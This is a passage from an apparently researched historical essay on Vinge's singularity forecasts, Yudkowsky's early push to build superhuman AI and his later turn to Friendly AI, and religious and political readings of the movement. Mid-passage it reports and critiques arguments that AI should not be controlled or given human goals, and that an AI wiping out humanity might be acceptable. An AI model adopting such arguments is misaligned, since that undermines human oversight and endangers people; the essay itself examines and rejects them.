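Unemployment is the sign with the least support. Vinge meant a lasting loss of work, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". In American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, August 2025) found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Yale's Budget Lab (*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, October 2025) found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole. A fall among young workers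 could be the start of what Vinge described, or the kind of shift between jobs that he excluded. Both studies came out before the models of 2026, so they don't measure those models' effect on employment.

### Software that people grow

Vinge thought how people made software was an especially important clue. In his 2003 notes he named two trends to watch, the fate of large software projects and the use of biological methods in large networks of processors. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), given to computer professionals, developed the second trend, describing programming as a form of evolution, embryology, training or even sociology.

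Vinge expected this approach to suit what he called "Mongo Projects", very large projects whose customers can't say exactly what they want but are sure they will recognize success. Developers now train chatbots partly this way, by having people choose the better of two answers. He also predicted that the new software would waste far more computing power than even the worst programmers of 2005 did, and that the waste would be hard to find. This fits neural networks well, since their developers often can't say what a given connection is for.

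In 1998 he had asked whether anyone would trust such unpredictable software with human lives. He thought people would if the system was complex enough, since they had long relied on animals, such as Lassie. Waymo's driverless cars, which rely heavily on trained neural networks, are a good test. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. People do trust the software, but it still makes mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make.

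This sign has come true more clearly than any of Vinge's others, and it was also the most useful. In 1998 large neural networks were a minority interest, and many programmers would have expected them to fail.

### Signs that it was not

In his 2007 talk, Vinge listed symptoms of the "Age of Failed Dreams", the future in which nobody masters the software. Projects would fail too badly for any amount of money to hide, and their owners would have to abandon them. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky, whereas human controllers occasionally direct two into each other. Data storage would be among the last hardware to stop improving, because its structure is simple and regular. People would have superb audiovisual entertainment, and enormous databases that no software could use properly.

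Large failures still happen, such as the October 2025 fault in an automated system at Amazon's cloud service that disrupted thousands of websites and apps. But Vinge acknowledged in 1998 that some disasters would occur even on the way to the singularity, so outages alone prove little. A better test is whether disappointed customers stop buying faster machines, which is the next step in the sequence he described.

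So far the opposite has happened. Android Authority (December 2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, reported that the market researcher IDC estimates supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. Demand could still fall if companies cancelled orders because of investors' doubts about the returns on AI spending, which Reuters (November 2026) described in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. Hardware progress could then slow much as Vinge imagined, though because of disappointing profits and not necessarily bad software.

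### Vinge's long view

Vinge gave the 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years. He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But long-term planning would be nearly useless if it happened, so he discussed the futures in which planning might help.

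Vinge sketched three scenarios. In one, nuclear rivalry returns and civilization ends in a "bad afternoon". In the Golden Age, population declines peacefully and everybody reaches a high standard of living. In the Wheel of Time, disasters knock civilization down repeatedly, and it recovers each time. He feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007), his main worry was that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet. He wanted much cheaper spaceflight, so that self-sufficient settlements could survive a disaster on Earth and learn from one another's histories. He also recommended research on longer lives, since people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal stake in the distant future. Even without a singularity, he thought humans would eventually become something greater, perhaps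 in 20,000 or 50,000 years.

### Right dates and right reasons

Good's dates of 1978 and 2000 failed, and so did Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010. Vinge's shorter forecast was that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and it was not superhuman in any general sense. The forecast becomes almost impossible to check if one argues that the means already existed and people had yet to use them properly.

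Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. In 2007 he described the singularity as the creation of beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and the AI of December 2026 does not meet that standard. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. Skill at producing proofs seems partly separate from the judgment needed to pick a good research question.

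Current forecasters nevertheless expect the rest soon. In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, all the forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, Vinge's range will probably hold, and Cotra's median of 2052 will be decades too late despite her more careful method.

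A correct date would still be weak evidence for the reasoning behind it, because Vinge's range spanned twenty-five years and the brain comparison can produce almost any year from 2000 to 2045. Stronger evidence would be that he expected steadily improving hardware to make superhuman intelligence possible and software to lag behind. He had also become wary of his own method. His first piece of advice in a 2005 talk to computer professionals was "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

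Good, by contrast, got his dates wrong by decades but was right that the machine would be a neural network. He expected it to be highly parallel and thought its teachers would train it with positive and negative reinforcement. He also expected it to be fluent in ordinary language without anyone first solving all the problems of meaning. This is a fair description of a chatbot in 2026, though he was wrong to think the connections inside it might be tiny radio transmitters.

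## How did the singularity become a goal with its own organisation?

Yudkowsky wanted to choose the date of the singularity, whereas most people who gave a date were guessing when it would arrive. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, he explained that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target rather than a prediction, and wrote that "The Singularity is when we make it". Within five years of first writing about the idea, he had a mailing list, a plan and a nonprofit institute devoted to bringing it about. During the same period, he began to change his mind about whether superhuman minds would be good.

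### A library book and a web page

As a boy, Yudkowsky read science fiction and *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future. He wanted to upload himself, walk through his favorite fictional worlds and build a planet of his own. Then he borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and found, on page 47, Vinge's sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity". In his list post of September 1998, Yudkowsky recalled that he first thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

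Within months, Yudkowsky had written "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to the Extropians list on November 18, 1996, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), as a page of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". He meant it to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible smarter beings would be, and to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

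The same message announced a second page, "Algernon's Law", named after the laboratory mouse in a Daniel Keyes story. The law holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made the change already. The page still offered a practical guide to enhancing people, so Yudkowsky had not yet settled on AI as the only route.

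### What "smarter" meant

Two weeks later, a subscriber who signed as Twirlip objected that intelligence might level off at some universal limit. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* and quoted the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend, and what it can invent.

The definition depends on "semantic primitives", the units that a mind takes in without effort. A child learning to read works through the letters c, a and t, while an adult sees the word "cat" and can attend to the sentence. Yudkowsky compared the difference between inventing an idea and understanding it to the difference between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Filling in a very large sudoku, for example,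 seems to take far longer than checking a completed one.

A "Perceptual Transcend" occurs when the structures one generation of minds has to build become the primitives of the next. To the new minds, whatever people can now comprehend is obvious in retrospect, and whatever people can now invent is simply obvious. A mind one step above ours might take in a long proof as easily as a person recognizes a face. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power. Programmers would automate the recognition of every structure people already understand, and the new mind would build further structures from them.

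He admitted that nobody knew whether new types of thought would appear at the higher level, and he had invented the concept "over the course of maybe thirty seconds". Damien Sullivan later borrowed the term when he argued that people can in principle follow any mind's reasoning. A being with an instinctive grasp of infinite numbers, he wrote, would just have more wired in, much as dogs probably have an inborn sense of number. Yudkowsky had already dismissed this kind of argument as irrelevant in practice in his reply to Twirlip, because people might need billions of years to simulate such a mind's thoughts.

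None of the definition's four parts concerns what a mind wants. To conclude that smarter minds would also be good, Yudkowsky needed another argument.

### The case for haste

Yudkowsky started with how people justify small actions. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, the reason for crossing the room disappears. Most such chains of reasons end in a desire that came from evolution or upbringing and that nobody ever justified. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that would justify itself.

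He developed the argument further in his 1998 comment and in a longer companion piece. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral questions have true answers, and these are the same for everyone.
2. People have argued about them for thousands of years without finding those answers.
3. Minds smarter than people are more likely to find them.
4. A mind that finds the true answer will act on it.
5. Creating such minds is therefore the best interim goal, whatever the final goal turns out to be.
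6. People should not impose goals of their own on an AI, because those goals may be wrong and may stop it from acting on the right ones.

The last step rules out Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Yudkowsky thought such rules could backfire badly. An AI told to serve humans, for example, might come to think "humans" meant robots. He wanted programmers to give an AI only goals that rested on reasoning. If the reasoning went wrong, the AI would find no reason to do anything and would stop, whereas an AI with imposed goals would carry on. His "Prime Directive of Artificial Intelligence" forbade people to lie to an AI or to control it "except with truthful logic".

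This safeguard works only if a mistake removes the AI's goal. A mistake could also replace one goal with another, since an AI could misunderstand "find the true answer" as easily as "serve humans".

Yudkowsky also had a way to deal with the possibility that life has no meaning, which he reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). If nothing matters, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which action is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if life has meaning, building superhuman minds is worth 60 and holding back is worth 30. If the chance that life has meaning is 90 percent, building scores 54 and holding back scores 27. If the chance is 10 percent, the scores are 6 and 3, so building still scores higher.

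Yudkowsky warned readers not to trust this reconstruction because he found his old writings too painful to reread, but texts from the time support it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave "life is meaningless" a moderate probability and noted that it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". In September 1998 he told the list that his commitment hardly depended on whether the chances of the various dark possibilities were 0 or 90 percent.

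### Where the argument fails

The fourth step is the weakest, because a mind can know what people consider right, and why, without wanting to do it. Bostrom's 1998 comment describes a superintelligence that wants only to make park benches. It might understand the objections to a universe full of benches better than any philosopher does, and still make the benches. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had pictured "should" as an essence that compels any mind that works it out, and had then assumed, without noticing, that this was what people mean by "right".

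Yudkowsky believed the fourth step because he thought a mind that keeps redesigning itself would lose any goal that lacks deep support. If an arbitrary goal disappeared in any one redesign, nothing would bring it back, whereas a rational goal could be worked out again. In *Singularity Analysis*, he gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some point the rational goals were certain to win, at least in an AI that people could design. The essay also lists sixteen ways in which human life might continue alongside superhuman minds. The last, which he rated "very slightly plausible", is that those minds might keep essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that people had given them.

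But a self-improving mind uses its present goals to choose its own redesigns. Yudkowsky now illustrates this on his website with an imaginary pill that makes people want to kill. Gandhi would refuse it because he knows he would then kill people, which he doesn't want. A mind that can modify itself precisely should likewise tend to keep the goals it started with. If this is right, a bad goal could last as long as a good one. The idea that goals persist is close to the assumption behind Bostrom's track hypothesis, and it nearly reverses what Yudkowsky believed in 1998.

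The argument about meaninglessness fails too. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, it would work just as well if every outcome were worth 100 instead of zero, so it didn't depend on outcomes being meaningless. It also leaves out a third possibility, that things matter because people care about them, with no further moral truth for another mind to discover. In that case, a mind that wiped out humanity would destroy what matters. Suppose holding back is then worth 100 and building worth nothing. Building is the better choice only if the original case, in which moral truths exist, is more than about three times as likely as this one.

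Yudkowsky saw this problem in 1998, when he wrote that if morality depended on the observer, he "could be suicidally wrong". But his decision procedure put rational goals, even hypothetical ones, ahead of arbitrary ones, and he counted ordinary human desires as arbitrary. He therefore never weighed the third possibility against the others.

### "I'm with Them"

In his 1996 reply to Twirlip, Yudkowsky concluded that superhuman minds would be ethical "and they won't knock us off". By 1998 he had noticed that the second claim did not follow from the first. If only superhuman minds can discover what is right, people can't know in advance that doing right includes keeping people alive.

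His comment for Hanson opened with a warning that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superhuman minds would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but if it came to a choice, he wrote, "I'm with Them". He said that anyone they exterminated would understand their reasons and agree if made equally intelligent. In the September post, he accepted that he, the people he loved and the rest of humanity might all die painfully, perhaps for no better reason than efficiency. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

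In the calmer *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that people's fate depended on whether superhuman minds would still need to economize on matter, whether they would value humans, and whether they would force humans to become like them.

| Need to economize? | Value humans? | Force the change? | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not matter | Death |
| Yes | Yes | Does not matter | They become superhuman or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
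| No | Yes | Yes | They become superhuman |
| No | Yes | No | They live on in comfort until they choose to change |
| No | No | Does not matter | The superhuman minds leave them alone, or give them all the computing power they want |

He wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and that the arguments changed monthly. He had concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers and didn't need one, because he could follow the interim goal regardless. He should have been suspicious of reasoning that made a plan equally good whether or not everybody died.

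Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both a "Good Thing" and close to inevitable. In his reply, Vinge admitted to "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and said that knowing his own bias should make him very careful. He wrote that pairing a claim that something is good with an "Inevitable Tide of Time" was powerful, and had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He added that the combination is sometimes true, and recommended comparing events with forecasts as they unfold.

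Presenting the singularity as both unstoppable and good is persuasive partly because each claim distracts from doubts about the other. People who question whether the change would be good hear that nobody can stop it anyway, and talk of its benefits draws attention away from doubts about whether it is coming.

### A list for people with resources

Yudkowsky thought the singularity needed activists because something worse might happen first. He believed that molecular nanotechnology would lead to a very short war across the whole planet, which might leave nobody alive to build an AI. People could still influence whether the singularity or the war came first, so he needed collaborators.

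In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) invited extropians on April 5, 1999 to join a new list called Singularitarians, and asked them not to post until it opened on April 11. The charter gives the opening date as Sunday, March 11, which must be a slip, since April 11 was a Sunday, while March 11 was a Thursday and had already passed.

He called the Extropians list the parent of the new one and praised it for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had repeatedly heard complaints that its subscribers rarely discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do it, and that too many posts were poor. The new list was for sharing advice, money, business ideas and contacts, and he approved each member himself. Members could contribute "time, brains, influence, or money". He thought brains were already in oversupply, so he was willing to let in "any random millionaire" who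 might be interested, while applicants with nothing scarce to offer faced much stricter standards.

Yudkowsky wanted most posts to be announcements. Someone could respond to an opinion article and its author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. Members could vote to find out what the group believed, and if at least 80 percent agreed on a view, they could write that "Singularitarians think" it. He also treated posts as semi-confidential unless their writers marked them as public.

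The charter excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics, morality and "Whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal, but otherwise had to take such questions to the Extropians list. These rules probably made the list more practical. They also kept members who were planning the singularity together from properly debating there whether superhuman minds would be good, which was the most doubtful part of the case for building them.

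### Principles and a plan

By September Yudkowsky was thinking about a more formal organization. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the extropians how the Extropy Institute had started, and also the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. He asked about their charters, first donors and volunteers. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know", he wrote, adding that he was not promising anything.

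On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what Singularitarians stood for. Someone else had earlier defined a Singularitarian as a person who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000) changed the word to mean someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and "who works to that end". He rated activism at 25 percent for helping when an opportunity came along, 50 percent for looking for opportunities, and 80 percent for creating them through full-scale planning.

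Of his other principles, these had the most practical consequences:

- *Ultratechnology*: the singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. Religious motives were acceptable as long as they stayed out of the engineering.
- *Globalism*: Singularitarians must be willing to share whatever fate they expect for everyone else. Someone who wanted to upload first and leave the rest behind did not qualify, but someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity did, provided they expected to die too.
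- *Independence*: nobody has authority over other Singularitarians. If Alice funds Bob's plan and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, each of them is using the others to reach a goal that all three already had.
- *Nonsuppression*: Singularitarians should not try to hold back one another's technologies.

Yudkowsky applied the last principle even to nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would only hand the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that legislators who regulated nanotechnology would soon regulate AI as well. This made a rule of conduct out of Vinge's argument that competition defeats bans. For anyone who accepted the rule, reaching AI sooner was almost the only defense left.

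He also felt that every delay meant more deaths. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, about 55 million a year, and that he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the singularity. These deaths were a strong reason to hurry if the resulting minds would save people, but no reason to hurry if they might kill people.

His 2000 plan set out how to meet its 2010 deadline. An open-source project, like the one behind the Linux operating system, would develop the basic design of an AI. Companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for further improvements. When the AI was good enough, the Singularitarians would rent supercomputers and run the "Last Program", the seed AI that would improve itself past human level. The plan also called for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and as little attention as possible from politicians and television. If American law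 became too inconvenient, the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

The plan needed a nonprofit institute to pay people to work full-time and to accept tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He did not count on money from many small donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large gifts.

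The institute was founded in July 2000, and it soon made much of the plan obsolete. Yudkowsky had wanted to distribute the future "across the shoulders of a planet", but he added a note to the plan explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a small private research team to build one with fewer resources. There might then be no need for an AI industry or open-source development.

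The plan also shows how little Yudkowsky worried about an AI's goals at the time. It defines failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. An AI killing every human would not count as failure, because the AI would remain. He did add that a war with billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

### Shock levels

Yudkowsky ran another mailing list called SL4, which stood for "shock level four". The name came from a scale that he had devised for classifying people by which ideas about the future they could consider calmly. In outline, it looked like this:

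| Level | Ideas that no longer shock |
|---|---|
| 0 | Existing technology |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred |
| 2 | An end to aging, travel between planets, major genetic engineering |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading |
| 4 | The singularity and the complete redesign of minds |

The scale was practical advice about persuasion. Yudkowsky thought that people could usually cope with ideas one level above their own, but that ideas two levels up would frighten them. Someone still nervous about virtual reality might listen to a case for ending aging but would recoil from uploading. SL4 was for people who had reached the top of the scale, so its subscribers could skip introductory explanations.

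Because the scale measures familiarity rather than correctness, it has no obvious place for a person who has studied the singularity carefully and rejected it, and enthusiasts could too easily mistake such a person for someone in shock. Yudkowsky extended the scale downward in the *Principles*, where he assigned Luddites, people who want to suppress technology, to "Shock Level Negative Two".

### The turn to Friendly AI

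In April 2001 he revised the *Principles* while he was still changing his mind. He recalled a time when he "was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that super-ethical meant kindness and love. He now thought that superintelligent probably did mean super-ethical, but that it was unknown whether this meant kindness and love. "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI", he added, "things have gotten a bit more complicated."

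On June 15, the institute published Yudkowsky's long explanation of the new idea, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky argued that designers could not rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such methods would eventually fail as it improved. They also had to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Its good behavior therefore had to come from its own goals.

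The stakes now included arbitrarily large benefits from success and arbitrarily large harm from failure. A skeptic might imagine an AI that was asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. In 1998 Yudkowsky might have wondered whether the AI knew best, but in 2001 he observed that everyone in the audience, including the skeptic, could tell that this outcome was unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments, it might avoid the disaster without a special rule against it.

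To show what the AI would have to understand, he invented a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favor the right and the Sinisters the left, and both have made it a moral cause. But both ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side causes fewer accidents and choose it. The example is easy because the two groups share a goal, so it is less helpful for cases where people want different things even after they agree on the facts.

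Yudkowsky kept much of his old view. He still disliked fixed rules like Asimov's, and wanted an AI with enough philosophical ability to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. His table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. But he no longer expected good goals to emerge from intelligence alone, and now thought that somebody had to design a mind that would look for them and could fail to do so.

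It took him longer to change his plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing in late 2002 that for six years he had avoided letting new beliefs change what he did. He had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." His other essay of that month criticizes the interim goal most directly. "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding", he wrote, however good the excuse for hurrying.

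By then Yudkowsky had also revised his theory of what a Friendly AI should achieve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. This made human wishes the starting point, whereas in 1998 he had dismissed them as arbitrary. It also left open what to do if well-informed people would still disagree, which readers were asking him about four years later.

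The change reversed Yudkowsky's attitude to speed. In the comments on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could treat good goals as a separate part of an AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He added that researchers would not see what the problem required until they could forget their rivals and "the ticking clock". Legg answered that this did not change his point. He said a small group was trying to solve a harder problem than its competitors with fewer methods, so its work would probably have little effect on humanity's future.

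Another reader asked how much safety research would be enough, given that a careful group could also lose by waiting. For example, the group's AI might have a 50 percent chance of being safe today and an 80 percent chance in two years, while a careless rival's would have a 10 percent chance. Waiting would then be better only if the rival had less than about a 43 percent chance of finishing in those two years. In 2000 Yudkowsky had worried almost entirely about another group finishing first, but in 2008 he thought the greater danger was starting before anyone knew how to make the machine safe.

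## Was enthusiasm for the singularity religious or political?

In November 1996, a week after Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians list, another subscriber posted a parody of a Christian creed. In *A Protestation of Faith*, Crosby (1996) had the faithful declare, "We believe in the Singularity Allmighty", and wait for "the insurrection of uploads". The spirit of the web spoke to them through "the invisible hand of the market". Crosby was mocking religious hope and free-market politics together, and later critics compared enthusiasm for the singularity to both.

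### "Singularity-worship"

On December 2 the joke turned into an argument. Anders Sandberg had posted what he called his bimonthly reaction, "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" (a meme is an idea that spreads from person to person). He complained that many extropians considered the singularity easy and inevitable. He saw no more support for this than for the inevitability of the "dictatorship of the proletariat", the workers' rule that Marxists expected after capitalism, and asked for a well-researched paper if anyone had one. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship*, joking about "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" (the Rapture is the moment when some Protestants expect God to lift believers into heaven). He pointed out that subscribers could not agree on what the singularity was, when it would come, or whether it would be good.

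Several people worried that the idea made its believers idle. James Rogers called it "an excuse not to do anything" and advised people to act as though the singularity would never happen. Peter McCluskey found the idea one of the most powerful motivators possible. He argued that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person deciding whether friendly or hostile beings would dominate the future. Sandberg guessed that so much responsibility would frighten 95 percent of people rather than motivate them.

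McCluskey did admit that the idea made him more complacent about research into cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Eugene Leitl replied, "See? The harm's done, already", and asked who would have developed a decent procedure by the time McCluskey was dying.

Yudkowsky granted that his views might look like "religious ecstasy" but denied that he had taken them from the Apocalypse. He said they came from experience, such as reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and realizing that he would never match its author. He also wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible, and asked how that could lead to inactivity.

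His reply answered the charge of passivity well but the charge of faith poorly. In the same message he told his opponents that every argument against the singularity came from "your merely human mind", though the arguments for it came from human minds too. Dismissing all objections in advance resembles dogmatism, and it would be faulty reasoning even if the singularity were certain.

Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip, asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure. Sullivan borrowed three imaginary programming languages from Hofstadter's book. In BLoop, the number of times a step repeats must be fixed in advance. FLoop has no such restriction and can compute anything that any computer can. GLoop would be more powerful still, but there may be no such thing. Sullivan compared Yudkowsky to BLoop, which sees how far FLoop surpasses it and wrongly concludes that a GLoop must surpass FLoop.

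In his reply, Yudkowsky defined smartness and described his model of minds for which all human knowledge is obvious. He conceded that his earlier statements had sounded like "pure faith", but said that a sentence such as "The Powers [superhuman minds] will be ethical" rested on 20 kilobytes of reasoning about goals. He asked whether the statement was now "sufficiently atheist for you".

At the end of December, Hara Ra quoted Yudkowsky's argument that a smart enough Power would search for the meaning of life, and observed that the thread became theology if one substituted "God" for "Powers". The substitution doesn't refute the argument, but it draws attention to its weakest step. Yudkowsky inferred that a smart enough machine would be good, much as theologians have long argued that a supremely wise being must be good. He later abandoned this inference.

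### Hope and evidence

Some of Hanson's commentators returned to the comparison in 1998. David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the belief that knowledge and skill can raise people to a higher state. He listed Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies as earlier examples. His current example was faith in encrypting every message, which some of the list's subscribers shared. He wrote that such dreams often came with contempt for contemporary society.

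Brin then said he too believed a singularity was very likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading faster than wisdom, which is a reason to want a wiser civilization but not evidence that one is coming.

Max More thought the singularity owed much of its attraction to "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He took this as a reason to examine the idea carefully, but his objections about research and slow organizations didn't depend on the comparison. Damien Broderick called it "a pity" that the predicted dates were so close to those of superstitious people, and Vinge agreed.

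Of his three meanings of "singularity", Sandberg considered the transcension, in which people become more than human, the most dangerous. In a passage Broderick quoted, he complained that many discussions of it ended when somebody said that nobody could predict anything afterwards, much as believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also left people feeling helpless before what they took to be destiny. An earlier example is Yudkowsky's statement in the 1996 thread that there was no use in discussing anything that takes place in a world with transhumans.

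Vinge told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that reasoning about technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having a bias was at least self-deceiving.

His admission is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't make his conclusion less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impartial person has a 90 percent chance of coming to believe in the singularity if it is real and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who starts with even odds and learns that this person believes in it should raise the probability to 75 percent. If a hopeful person has a 90 percent chance of believing in it either way, learning of that person's belief should leave the probability at 50 percent, because the belief is evidence neither for nor against the singularity.

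### What scholars of religion found

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He worked mainly from the books of Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and not from the mailing lists. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, developed the parallels:

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
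|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal |
| A new world | God establishes a kingdom without evil | Intelligent machines and uploaded minds inhabit cyberspace |
| Transformed people | The saved receive glorified bodies | People live on as software, and simulation brings back the dead |

These parallels are close, and Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest". They fit Vinge less well, because he does not promise salvation in his 1993 essay and says the new minds might wipe out the human race.

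Geraci went further and called the beliefs a result of the Jewish and Christian tradition. As evidence he cited Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where a prominent roboticist wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but it is weak evidence that Christianity made anyone want to upload their minds. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, found similar hopes in the ancient story of Gilgamesh, a king who seeks immortality, and in a Buddhist prophecy of people who live 80,000 years. Fear of death could explain all of these hopes.

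Geraci sensibly set aside whether the predictions were accurate, because comparing them with religion can't settle that. In *Mind Children*, one of the main texts Geraci studied, Moravec imagined resurrecting the dead by simulation and forecast when cheap computers would have the power of a brain. The hardware arrived roughly when he predicted, but nobody has resurrected the dead. Because both forecasts came from the same hopeful author, a reader in 1988 had to study chips and brains to judge which one to trust.

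Most transhumanists would reject the religious label. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, reported a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. About two-thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular. Geraci's case does not depend on what people call themselves, because he used a definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but the definition is so broad that an argument about whether apes should have rights might fit it too.

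The community also disagreed about whether to admit religious believers. In October 1997 More predicted that there would be Christian, Islamic and Mormon versions of transhumanism. Bostrom wanted to define transhumanism so that it excluded them, and compared "Islamic Transhumanism" to "Christian Science". More's prediction was right. By 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association was drawing detailed parallels between the singularity and the Millennium of Mormon prophecy, and Hughes later listed it among the largest transhumanist groups.

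### The politics of the extropians

In January 1999 a subscriber wrote that the singularity was inevitable and would harm his enemies, meaning the government. Sandberg answered that using singularities to get rid of bad government was "a bit like using x-ray lasers to sharpen pencils".

The subscriber held an extreme form of a common extropian attitude. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, More and Morrow listed libertarian politics among their magazine's subjects in the first issue. In 1991 they published essays on spontaneous order, including one that drew on David Friedman's anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that competing private firms should provide even law and policing. More told McClellan in 1995 that new research on complex systems supported the same politics, because it suggested the need for "a system without people in the middle". That is a large leap, since the ability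 of a flock of birds to organize itself doesn't show that a country should do without a government. When McClellan raised the charge of elitism, More said that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

Extropians disputed whether they had to be libertarians. In the same 1997 exchange, Bostrom described extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism. More called this misleading. He said his *Principles* had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, though nobody could uphold spontaneous order while wanting an all-powerful state. Bostrom apologized, but he recalled that several people had scolded a subscriber named Erik Moeller for debating "basics", which in practice seemed to mean the merits of libertarianism. He also asked whether someone could be an extropian while believing that only a world dictatorship can stop nanotechnology from ending life on Earth.

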